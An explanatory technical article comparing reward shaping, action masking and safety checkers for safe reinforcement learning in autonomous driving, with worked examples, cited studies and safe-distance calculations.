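# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: reward shaping, action masking and safety checkers compared

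## What does it mean for a driving policy to learn safely?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In autonomous driving, the program learns a policy, a rule that maps what the controlled vehicle (the "ego vehicle") observes to an action. Engineers don't have to specify a response to every traffic situation, but the policy has to make mistakes to learn, and on a road a mistake can cause a crash. Safe reinforcement learning methods try to prevent such crashes while the policy is learning, once it is in service, or both.

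### One lane change as a learning problem

Suppose a car on a two-lane highway has come up behind a slow lorry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes such a situation with 29 numbers, which together form the state. Twenty-five of them give the position, velocity and heading of the car itself (the ego vehicle) and of the four vehicles ahead of and behind it in its own lane and the next. The other four record the current lane, the target lane, whether the car is close to the line between lanes, and the desired speed. If one of the four neighbouring places is empty, the program fills it with an imaginary vehicle at the edge of the perception range. An imaginary vehicle ahead drives at the speed limit and one behind stands still, so neither gets in the way. The policy then picks one of five actions: faster, idle (hold the speed),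 slower, lane left or lane right.

After each action the policy receives a reward, which is a single number. The Farama Foundation, which publishes the small driving simulator highway-env, gives a typical formula:

R = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

Here v is the current speed, "collision" is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, and the engineer sets the weights a and b. The default task on the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page has four lanes and 50 vehicles, with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0.1 for driving on the right.

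The policy learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. For the lane change, suppose that a is 1, b is 10, γ is 0.9 and speeds run from 20 to 30 metres per second. Staying behind the lorry at 22 metres per second earns 0.2 per step, for a return of 2. Overtaking and then cruising at 28 earns 0.8 per step, for a return of 8. If the lane change ends in a crash with probability p, its expected return is roughly 8(1 − p) − 10p, which is higher than the return from staying behind the lorry whenever p is below one third. A policy that maximises the return will therefore accept a 30 per cent chance of a crash. A larger b lowers this threshold, but no finite b brings it to zero.

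At the start of training these values are unknown, so the policy has to explore by trying actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict. It usually takes the best action found so far, but with some small probability it takes a random one. If another car is alongside on the left, a random "lane left" causes a collision. Yan and colleagues therefore regard trial and error as fundamentally at odds with putting such a system on the road.

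Two algorithms that recur in this field, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), are model-free, meaning that they learn from experience without building a model of the traffic. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) surveyed around 100 studies that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found that more than 80 per cent relied on model-free methods.

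A DQN is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. To keep training stable, the algorithm learns from a random sample of stored experience and computes its targets with a slowly updated copy of the network. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so it needs a fixed list of actions to compare.

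PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. After a batch of driving, it makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Its objective offers no further gain once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction of its old value, typically 10 or 20 per cent, which limits how much a single batch can change the policy. PPO works with either a fixed list of actions or continuous quantities such as a steering angle.

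Policies also differ in what counts as an action. The five actions above are high-level. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page, they only set a target lane and speed, which ordinary controllers turn into steering and throttle. A policy with low-level actions sets those controls itself. In highway-env, it chooses an acceleration between −5 and 5 metres per second squared and a steering angle of up to 45 degrees either way. Some systems combine the two. *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses an upper policy that plans target positions and a lower one that outputs acceleration and steering. The choice matters for safety because a program can test each of five manoeuvres before every decision, but it cannot test every steering angle in a continuous range.

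### Crashes during training and crashes afterwards

Safe learning can mean that the vehicle behaves safely while the policy is still learning (training-time safety) or that the finished policy behaves safely (deployment-time safety), and a method can provide one without the other.

In a simulator, a crash ends the episode, reduces the reward and leads to a restart. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that visits to unsafe states can even help a learner to generalise. If a policy trains entirely in simulation, crashes during training waste little more than computing time, and what matters is whether the policy still crashes by the end. A good score does not show that the crashes have stopped. In a grid-world test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unprotected learner earned a reasonable reward for crossing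 a slippery cliff but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

A policy that learns on a real car makes its early errors while driving it. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real car, did all its exploration on the vehicle with a safety driver on board. The reward was the distance covered before the driver took over. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) also relied on human takeovers. During the first 10,000 steps the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the human stepped in often; by 80,000 steps it could complete its route alone. In both projects, safety during training depended on a person reacting in time.

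In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that proposes a nearby point for the vehicle to steer towards. A program predicts the resulting motion and corrects the point if the motion would violate a safety condition. They tested policies with and without the correction, which separates the policy's own safety from the protection the program adds. In simulation, a variant that learned from task reward alone needed correction at 37 per cent of steps, and without correction it finished only 42 per cent of its runs safely. The full method also teaches the policy to reproduce the corrections and to avoid situations that will call for them. That policy needed correction at 0.7 per cent of steps and finished every run safely without it. On a real uncrewed ground vehicle, again without correction, the final policy passed 19 of 20 runs on a bend with two obstacles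 that it had not met in training. Twenty runs are little evidence that a vehicle is safe, and the ordinary tracking controller stayed on throughout. The results for the reward-only variant show that correction can hide how unsafe a policy is on its own.

### Three places to intervene

Suppose a car is in the ego vehicle's blind spot and the action "lane left" would cause a collision. An engineer can address this at three points.

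Reward shaping adds a term to the reward, such as a penalty for leaving too small a gap. Over many trials, the estimated value of "lane left" falls in states like this one. Until then, nothing blocks the action. Some theorists use "reward shaping" more narrowly, but in the driving literature it includes any safety penalty. A related method puts the penalties into a separate cost function and trains the policy to keep the expected cost under a limit. Koenighofer and colleagues treat this as a separate category, though it also works through the training objective and leaves every action available.

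Action masking acts before the choice. A program tests all five actions, strikes out "lane left", and the policy picks among the other four.

A safety checker tests only the action the policy has already chosen, such as "lane left", and if that action fails, the vehicle takes a different one. With action replacement, the substitute is a prepared or randomly sampled safe action, such as staying in lane and braking. With action projection, it is the safe action closest to the one the policy chose.

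*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes masking, replacement and projection with one function, φ(s, a), which equals 1 if a program has verified action a as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Masking limits the policy to actions with φ = 1. Replacement executes a if φ(s, a) = 1 and a substitute ψ(s) if not. Projection picks the action closest to a among those with φ = 1. This suits accelerations and steering angles, but discrete actions such as "slower" and "lane right" have no obvious distance between them.

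Highway-env contains a rudimentary form of both interventions, though neither accounts for other cars. At the edge of the road, its list of available actions omits the lane change that would take the car off the carriageway. If a policy picks that action anyway, the simulator carries out "idle" instead.

### A toy car with and without a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced the idea of placing such a program between the learner and the environment. One of their experiments uses a very simple driving task, in which a car has to circle a block clockwise in a 480 by 480 pixel world. At every step the car moves 3 pixels forward and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. Its state is its position and the sine and cosine of its heading, and a DQN chooses among eight headings. The car receives a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty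 for each step the other way. If it hits a wall, it receives a penalty and restarts.

The car has no brakes, so it can avoid a wall only by steering. The figures imply a turning circle with a radius of about 23 pixels. A car heading straight at a wall from closer than that will hit it whatever the policy does next. A useful shield must therefore forbid actions well before the crash.

Alshiekh and colleagues get this foresight by treating safety as a game between the car and its environment. They write the rule to enforce ("never hit a wall") in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and combine it with a simplified model of how the world can change. An algorithm then finds the states from which the car can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that keep it in those states. For the toy car, the shield's only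 input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall, and the computation took two seconds.

The shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each decision, which is action masking. A post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe, which is action replacement. After a replacement, the learner can either record a penalty for the action it proposed or credit that action with the reward the substitute earned. Crediting the action gives the learner no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, and penalizing it does not guarantee that they disappear, so in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

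The unshielded car collected more and more reward but was still crashing when the experiment ended. The shielded car, trained without punishments for overridden choices, learned faster and never crashed. In a separate grid-world experiment, the same researchers trained a learner with large penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield. It never reached the top score, though both the shielded learner and the ordinary unshielded learner did. The toy car's conditions are especially favourable to shielding because the walls don't move, the car's position is known exactly and there is no other traffic.

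The terminology has since become inconsistent. Alshiekh and colleagues use "shield" for a program that acts either before or after the policy chooses an action, while Koenighofer and colleagues distinguish pre-shielding from post-shielding. Li and colleagues call their correcting program a "filter", as does *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), and "safety layer" and "checker" are also used. From here on, whatever term the original researchers used, "action masking" means removing actions before the choice, "safety checker" means testing and correcting the action after the choice, and "shield" covers both.

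### Grades of assurance

Methods also differ in how much can be proved about their safety, and Krasowski and colleagues sort them into three grades. The lowest grade, which includes all reward shaping, offers no guarantee. The policy usually becomes safer with training, but it can try any action along the way.

A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of a violation. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a version in which an action is safe if the vehicle can afterwards keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε. They limit the horizon because even a tiny recurring risk makes a violation nearly certain given unlimited time. But the threshold applies anew at each decision, so it does not cap the risk of a whole journey. For example, a driver who takes an independent 1 per cent risk of crashing at each of 100 lane changes has a 63 per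 cent chance of at least one crash.

A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation occurs as long as the model's assumptions hold. Requiring one can reduce performance. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind with risk thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent. The two drones allowed a small risk learned faster and scored higher than both the unshielded drone and the zero-risk drone, which flew the long way round a building. Zero risk is impossible on a road because another driver can always swerve into the ego vehicle, so researchers usually aim for legal safety, which doesn't count collisions that others cause by breaking the rules.

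A shield's position does not determine how strong its safety guarantee is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compares two ways of monitoring the actions of a simulated car. One uses a neural network to estimate danger; it made violations during training much rarer but has no proof of safety. The other simulates what would happen after the proposed action, and its guarantee holds because a stationary car is known to be safe in that benchmark. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway would not be safe. Every hard guarantee depends on an assumption like this and on correct information about the surroundings. Koenighofer and colleagues observe that a shield can keep a vehicle out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised the object ahead.

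## How does reward shaping make driving safer, and why does it guarantee nothing?

Reward shaping leaves every action available, so the car's safety depends largely on the reward's terms and their weights.

### The terms of a driving reward

Most driving rewards are a sum of several terms. A typical one is

R = w₁ · progress − w₂ · collision − w₃ · closeness − w₄ · offset

Progress is the distance covered since the last decision, and collision marks a crash, as in the highway-env formula. Closeness is how far the gap to the vehicle ahead has fallen below a chosen minimum, and offset is the distance from the centre of the lane. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts relative to the others, for example how many metres of progress make up for one crash.

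*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards for lane changing and overtaking are fairly uniform. Many use time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Other common reward terms penalise breaches of traffic rules and, for passengers' comfort, harsh acceleration.

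A policy learns slowly from a collision term alone. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 10 that arrives 20 steps after a mistake counts for only 1.2 at the moment of the mistake, and the collision term gives no penalty until the car crashes. The closeness term lowers the reward at every step of tailgating, whether or not a crash follows. This frequent feedback about dangerous situations is the main way shaping makes driving safer.

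When a reward adds its terms together, a gain on one can offset a loss on another, so enough speed can make up for too small a gap. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) instead scores speed, lane position, heading and stability from 0 to 1 each and multiplies the scores. A car far out of its lane then gets almost no reward, however well it holds its speed.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

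Extra reward terms can produce behaviour that the designers did not intend. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

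Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of shaping that rules out this kind of loophole. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as an estimate of how promising the state is. When the vehicle moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. A move to a more promising state earns a bonus, and apart from discounting, the move back costs the same amount.

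To see what this does to the return, suppose that a drive passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The extra rewards, each discounted by its time step, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. These terms cancel, or "telescope", leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. The return of every policy shifts by the same amount, so the best policy without the extra reward is still the best with it. On the bicycle, riding a full circle would earn nothing extra.

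Ng and his colleagues also proved that no other added term leaves the best policy unchanged in every possible environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial Q-values. The engineer's knowledge is therefore a first guess, which experience corrects. A good guess can shorten training and so may prevent some crashes during training, but it cannot make the best policy more cautious than the original reward does.

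For example, let the potential be −5 whenever the car is within 10 metres of the vehicle ahead and 0 everywhere else. With γ close to 1, the car loses about 5 points when it closes in and gets them back when it drops back. If it crashes instead, the drive ends in a state with potential zero, so it also gets the 5 points back.

An ordinary safety penalty subtracts reward for every step the car spends within 10 metres of another vehicle and does not restore it when the car moves away. The penalty is therefore not potential-based, and it changes which policy is best. Engineers usually want this change, because a reward for progress alone would favour tailgating. But they give up the theorem's protection against side effects.

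Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and judged that at least 13 used shaping. None of the eight they studied in detail from those 13 separated the shaping terms from the measure of good driving or discussed whether shaping changed the best policy. Some shaping terms in the wider group could discourage good driving. One reward penalised lane changes, which would make a car less willing to move away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. Another encouraged the car to steer straight at all times.

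### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose every overtake earns 1 point and one in a thousand ends in a crash, which incurs a penalty of r points. The expected reward of an overtake is 1 − 0.001r. With a penalty of 500 this is 0.5, so the best policy overtakes at every opportunity and crashes about once in a thousand attempts. With a penalty of 2,000 it is −1, so the best policy never overtakes. The best policy switches between the two at a penalty of 1,000, but the crash risk of each overtake stays the same whatever the penalty.

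In real traffic, a policy can learn to distinguish wider gaps from narrower ones. It will then overtake where it estimates the chance of a crash to be below 1/r and stay behind elsewhere. With a penalty of 10,000, it will accept a risk of up to one in 10,000 per overtake. Shaping can therefore produce sensible, selective driving, but whoever sets the penalty also sets an acceptable crash rate, often without calculating it.

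Knox and colleagues used published rewards to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives normally and then crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards described in enough detail for the comparison, seven scored the crashing car higher.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. For example, if a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points, a parked car earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −90, the break-even point is nine completed trips per crash. Counting the 5 kilometres before the crash, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score at least as well as a parked car.

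The audit shows that a policy could score well on most of these nine rewards and still be far too dangerous for a road. A lenient reward doesn't prove that the trained car drives badly, because a policy can crash less often than its reward would allow. One of the nine rewards also came from a racing game, where road standards do not apply.

The leniency has a practical reason. Early in training the policy drives badly, and a heavy crash penalty can teach it that staying still yields more reward than driving, so the car stops moving and learns nothing more. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. All eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward terms or weights by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. Weights chosen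 this way suit the algorithm and simulator used for tuning, and nobody knows how well they will work elsewhere.

### Why rare crashes make learning noisy

Even a well-chosen penalty is hard to learn from when crashes are rare. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, considered a manoeuvre whose return lies between −1 and 1 if all goes well and is −r if it ends in a crash, which happens with probability p. To hold the crash probability down to p, the penalty r has to be much larger than 1/p. They then worked out the variance of the return, which measures how widely individual returns scatter around their average:

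Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

The dominant term comes entirely from the rare crashes, each of which contributes r².

The variance grows quickly as crashes become rarer. If r is 10/p and one manoeuvre in a thousand ends in a crash, the penalty is 10,000 and the variance is about 100,000. The standard deviation is then about 316 points, while a crash-free manoeuvre earns at most 1. It takes about 100,000 attempts to bring the error in the average reward down to 1 point, and about 100 million if one manoeuvre in a million ends in a crash. The safer the car becomes, the longer it takes to tell whether a change in the policy has made it safer still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind a crash probability of one in a billion, so the first crash would occur after a billion attempts on average.

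A standard remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, before each update. The three researchers argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They conclude that safety rules belong outside the learned part of the system. In their design, the policy chooses goals, such as a target speed and which cars to let through. A conventional planner then finds a path that meets those goals as well as it can within fixed safety constraints.

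The argument assumes that crashes occur at their natural rate, but engineers can stage dangerous situations far more often in a simulator. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) makes a similar variance argument and discusses computing updates from the rare critical events alone, since ordinary driving contributes nothing to the expected update. Penalties for small gaps or short times to collision also help, because the policy incurs them frequently. But the policy then learns to avoid small gaps, which is only roughly the same as avoiding crashes.

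### Shaped rewards in simulation

A risk penalty can work very well in simple settings. In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a small racing simulator in which one car drives along a track with obstacles and no other traffic. The default reward gave 1 point for reaching a new stretch of track, −600 for hitting an obstacle and −1 for risky driving, such as getting close to the edge. They raised the risk penalty to 200 and the bonus for new track to 1.4, trained three algorithms with each reward, and tested every policy over 1,000 episodes.

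The car trained by PPO left the track 721 times with the default reward and 5 times with the new one. With the new reward, it also drove close to the edge about 40 per cent less often. The car trained by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) hardly changed, with 771 departures before and 769 after, and the DQN car never left the track under either reward. Wu and his co-authors also lengthened the training episodes from 700 to 1,200 steps when they changed the reward, so the penalty may not account for all of PPO's improvement.

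Huang and colleagues compared 12 rewards in much harder conditions. They trained policies in a small simulated town in CARLA with 20 other cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles, and used the same network design for every policy. Results for four of the rewards show how much performance depends on the choice of terms. The figures are averages over three runs at the end of training. SAC is soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm suited to continuous steering and throttle.

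| Reward | Distance per episode | Average speed | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only (TIRL-SAC) | 14 m | 15.2 km/h | 130.77 |
| Weighted sum of speed, collision, lane centring and smooth steering (Chen-SAC) | 561 m | 25.06 km/h | 2.71 |
| Smooth control (ChatScene-PPO) | 672 m | 15.36 km/h | 1.66 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 1,347 m | 23.08 km/h | 1.61 |

The first reward is −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. A car that never moves therefore gets the highest possible score, and the trained car travelled very little. It collided in only 8 per cent of episodes, but its collision rate per kilometre was very high because it covered so short a distance. Its average speed was 15 km/h, which suggests that it did not simply stand still. Episodes also ended when the car strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane, which this reward did not penalise, so some of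 the short drives may have ended that way.

The weighted sum in the second row is close to the typical reward described earlier. It produced the fastest car of the 12, at about 25 km/h, with 2.71 collisions per kilometre. The researchers attribute this to the reward favouring efficiency over safety.

Their own reward measures risk with models that relate images to text. One model compares a top-down view of the road with two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. When a detector spots a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal, another model describes the danger in words. The results set the car's target speed, and the engineers remove these models after training. The policy kept its collision rate low even in a version of the experiment without an explicit collision penalty, which suggests that the policy learned much from the continuous terms of the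 reward. But this car, too, still had 1.61 collisions per kilometre at the end of training.

Penalties of different sizes can also teach a car to commit the lesser offence. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) trained cars in SMARTS, a driving simulator whose traffic reacts to the car being trained. Like many researchers, they first tried a large penalty for collisions and smaller ones for lesser offences. The car learned to drive off the road, which carried a smaller penalty, instead of learning to avoid the collision. If the penalty is 10 points for a crash and 5 for leaving the road, leaving the road is the better choice whenever a crash is more likely than not, which may be most of the time for an untrained car in heavy traffic.

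The problem was worst where the car needed a series of correct actions to stay out of trouble. Li, Kooij and Spaan observed this in their trials but give no figures. They settled on a penalty of 10 each for a collision, leaving the road and driving on the wrong side, all of which also ended the episode. They also tried a penalty based on time to collision. It sped up learning at first, but the final policy was worse than with the simple penalties, possibly because such measures capture only certain kinds of danger.

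### Reward machines and cost limits

An ordinary reward depends on the current state and action, so it cannot easily express a rule about the order of events, such as "return to your lane only after you have passed the lorry". A reward machine can express such a rule by dividing the task into stages, specifying which events lead from one stage to the next, and giving each stage its own rewards. An overtake might have the stages "behind", "alongside" and "ahead". Returning to the lane could earn 1 point in the stage "ahead" and lose 10 in the stage "alongside". The policy receives the current stage as an input, so it can learn different behaviour for each. Li, Jin and colleagues describe a simpler, related method with separate rewards for leaving the lane, passing and returning. A June 2026 study of highway driving used a reward machine.

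The feedback becomes more precise and arrives sooner, but a car that cuts in too early still only loses 10 points. Nothing prevents the manoeuvre, and a policy that is still exploring will sometimes select it.

Constrained reinforcement learning is the related method that keeps an expected cost, such as the number of crashes, under a limit d. The usual technique introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that is never negative, and maximises

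E[return] − λ · (E[cost] − d)

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost falls below. The engineer can then specify how many crashes are acceptable instead of guessing how many points to deduct for a crash.

However, the limit applies to an average. Suppose the overtake that earns 1 point and crashes once in 1,000 attempts is subject to a limit of one crash per 10,000 opportunities. A policy that always overtakes crashes at ten times the allowed rate. The algorithm therefore raises λ to 1,000, where overtaking and staying behind score equally well. The best policy within the limit then overtakes at one opportunity in ten, but each overtake is as dangerous as before.

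Trained policies often fail to meet even a limit on the average. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* that violations become rarer as the policy improves, so the algorithm has less to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua described the same difficulty with rare events for fixed penalties. In four simulated traffic scenarios, adding a Lagrange multiplier to SAC reduced the average collision rate only from 12 to 10 per cent.

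Li, Kooij and Spaan tested five constrained algorithms on overtaking, at an intersection and at a T-junction, both without traffic lights. They set the cost limit close to zero, at about one unsafe event in 1,000 episodes, so that training would push the cost down as far as possible. Their own algorithm, which explores in directions that should raise the reward without raising the cost, was the safest overall. In 2,000 test episodes per scenario, it collided 99 times while overtaking, 12 times at the intersection and 21 times at the T-junction. During training, it had between 1,123 and 1,794 collisions and road departures in each scenario.

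One competing algorithm had 97 collisions in the overtaking test, almost the same number, but ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes. This is a milder form of the trade-off between crashing and not driving. The researchers trained each algorithm only once per scenario because training took so long, so small differences between their results mean little. Some of the overtaking crashes were hard to avoid because other cars in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling.

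### What the engineer has to know

Reward shaping takes considerable expert knowledge, mostly to choose the terms, weights and measures of risk. A measure that suits one situation can fail in another. Time to collision works well for a car approaching a queue, but it is infinite for two cars travelling a metre apart at the same speed, because their closing speed is zero. A reward machine also needs a list of stages and events, and constrained learning needs a cost function and a limit.

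None of these methods needs a model of the traffic. The reward is computed from what happens in the simulator, so nobody has to specify in advance how hard another driver might brake or when a cyclist might swerve. Shaping works with both continuous steering and a short list of manoeuvres, and it adds no computation in the vehicle after training. It is also easy to combine with stronger protection, for instance by penalising the policy each time a safety checker steps in. Policies trained at very large scale by driving among copies of themselves rely on rewards alone.

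## What must an engineer know before an action can be called safe?

An action mask or safety checker, unlike reward shaping, has to assess an action before the car carries it out, so it needs a test that predicts what could happen. Its safety guarantee can only be as good as that test, which depends on what the engineer knows about the car, the road and the other drivers.

### The test that masks and checkers share

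The test is the safety function φ(s, a), which is 1 for verified actions and 0 for all others. Krasowski and colleagues write A_φ(s) for the set of verified actions in state s. This set lies inside the set of truly safe actions, A_s(s), which lies inside the set of all actions, A:

A_φ(s) ⊆ A_s(s) ⊆ A

Suppose that "idle", "slower" and "lane left" are all safe at some moment, but the program can verify only "idle" and "slower". The car then misses a harmless lane change, which reduces its performance but not its safety. Too much caution, however, makes the car useless. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) gives the example of a safety rule so conservative that the only action a program can verify at an urban intersection is standing still.

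An action that avoids a crash at the next step can still lead into a trap. The function therefore equals 1 only if every state s′ that could follow meets two conditions: s′ is itself safe, and s′ has at least one verified action of its own. Krasowski and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle starting in a state with a verified action can stay safe for the whole drive:

1. The starting state has a verified action, and the vehicle takes it.
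2. By the definition of φ, whatever state follows is safe and has a verified action too.
3. The same reasoning applies to that state, to the one after it, and so on until the drive ends.

As long as a mask or checker lets only verified actions through, the safety proof holds regardless of what the policy has learned, even if the policy is untrained and picks actions at random. These methods can therefore protect a car during training.

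φ is hard to compute because verifying one action requires showing that the next state also has a verified action, which depends on the state after that, and so on. Engineers can end this chain of checks in two ways. They can compute in advance a set of states that the vehicle never has to leave, and then check only that each action keeps it inside that set. Or they can predict a few seconds ahead and check that the vehicle ends up in a state already known to be safe.

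In traffic, which states are safe changes as the other cars move, so most of the verification has to happen while the car is driving. Krasowski points out that verifying a driving policy in advance would require listing every traffic situation it could meet, and repeating the verification after each update of the policy. A program that runs in the car only has to check the current situation.

### How much room does a car need to stop?

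The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. It doesn't give this distance in metres, but an engineer can work it out with a short calculation.

A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). Before it starts braking, it also covers δv during its reaction time δ. The car in front, travelling at v_f and braking at a_f, rolls on for v_f²/(2a_f), which gives the following car that much extra room. The safe distance is therefore

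d = δv + v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f)

or zero if the result is negative.

*Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek and Althoff, 2018) uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and, in most examples, braking of 8 metres per second squared. For a stationary obstacle, the last term is zero. At 13.4 metres per second (48 km/h), the car needs 4.0 + 11.2 metres, or about 15. At 36 metres per second (130 km/h), it needs 10.8 + 81 metres, or about 92. If the obstacle is a car also travelling at 36 metres per second with equally good brakes, the two braking terms cancel and 10.8 metres is enough.

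Comparing where two cars stop can miss a collision that happens before they stop. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, found this exception while working through every case in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the car ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second but can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. The car behind stops within 25 metres and the car ahead within 28, so the formula (leaving out the reaction time) allows them to start bumper to bumper. But the car behind gains 3.1 metres before it slows to the speed of the car ahead. If the gap is smaller than that, they collide while both are still moving. Pek and Althoff avoid this case by assuming that other vehicles can brake at least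 as hard as the ego vehicle.

The result also depends on what the following car does while reacting. Rizaldi and colleagues set the reaction time to zero, arguing that an autonomous vehicle reacts almost instantly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a widely used set of formal driving rules, more cautiously assumes that the following car accelerates throughout its reaction time (*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2020). If it accelerates at 4 metres per second squared, the 92 metres become about 97.

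### Where will the other cars be?

The safe distance covers a car already in front, but cars also enter the lane from the side. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 metres per second and a car in the next lane is 30 metres ahead, driving at 13.5. With the braking and reaction time above, the safe distance between them is 19.6 metres. One second later, the slower car has moved into the ego vehicle's lane and the gap has shrunk to 23.5 metres. This cut-in leaves more than the safe distance, so the ego vehicle has to be ready for it, which depends on how its program predicts other cars.

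The simplest prediction is that every car holds its speed and direction. It is easy to compute and works well for a fraction of a second. Under this prediction, the slower car in the example stays in its lane indefinitely, so the program approves a plan to drive past it.

Predicting the most likely behaviour is an improvement, because a model trained on real traffic may detect the first signs of a lane change. But if the model gives a 90 per cent chance that the car will stay in its lane, the program plans only for that and is wrong one time in ten. Wang and Althoff (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, therefore do not credit two earlier studies with a safety guarantee, because they predicted other drivers' behaviour with a neural network or a psychological model of regret.

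A third method assumes that, within each lane, any car ahead may brake as hard as it can. This works well for following because harder braking always leaves less room, so checking the hardest braking also covers gentler braking. Steering has no such worst case, because a car that swerves a little may end up right in front of the ego vehicle, while one that swerves a lot ends up beyond it. The method leaves out lane changes, so it does not account for a car cutting in.

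Set-based prediction computes every position that another car could reach under stated limits. Wang and Althoff combine three kinds of limit:

- **Physics:** the car cannot accelerate, brake or swerve beyond a maximum rate.
- **Road rules:** it stays in lanes it may use, does not reverse and keeps roughly to the speed limit.
- **Safe distance:** it does not cut in closer to the ego vehicle than the safe distance.

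Each limit gives a region that must contain the car if the car respects that limit, so a car that respects all three must be where the regions overlap. The program computes these regions for whole intervals of time, because checking only separate moments could miss a collision between them. In the example, the prediction includes the slower car moving into the ego vehicle's lane, so a plan to drive on at 20 metres per second has to leave room for that car.

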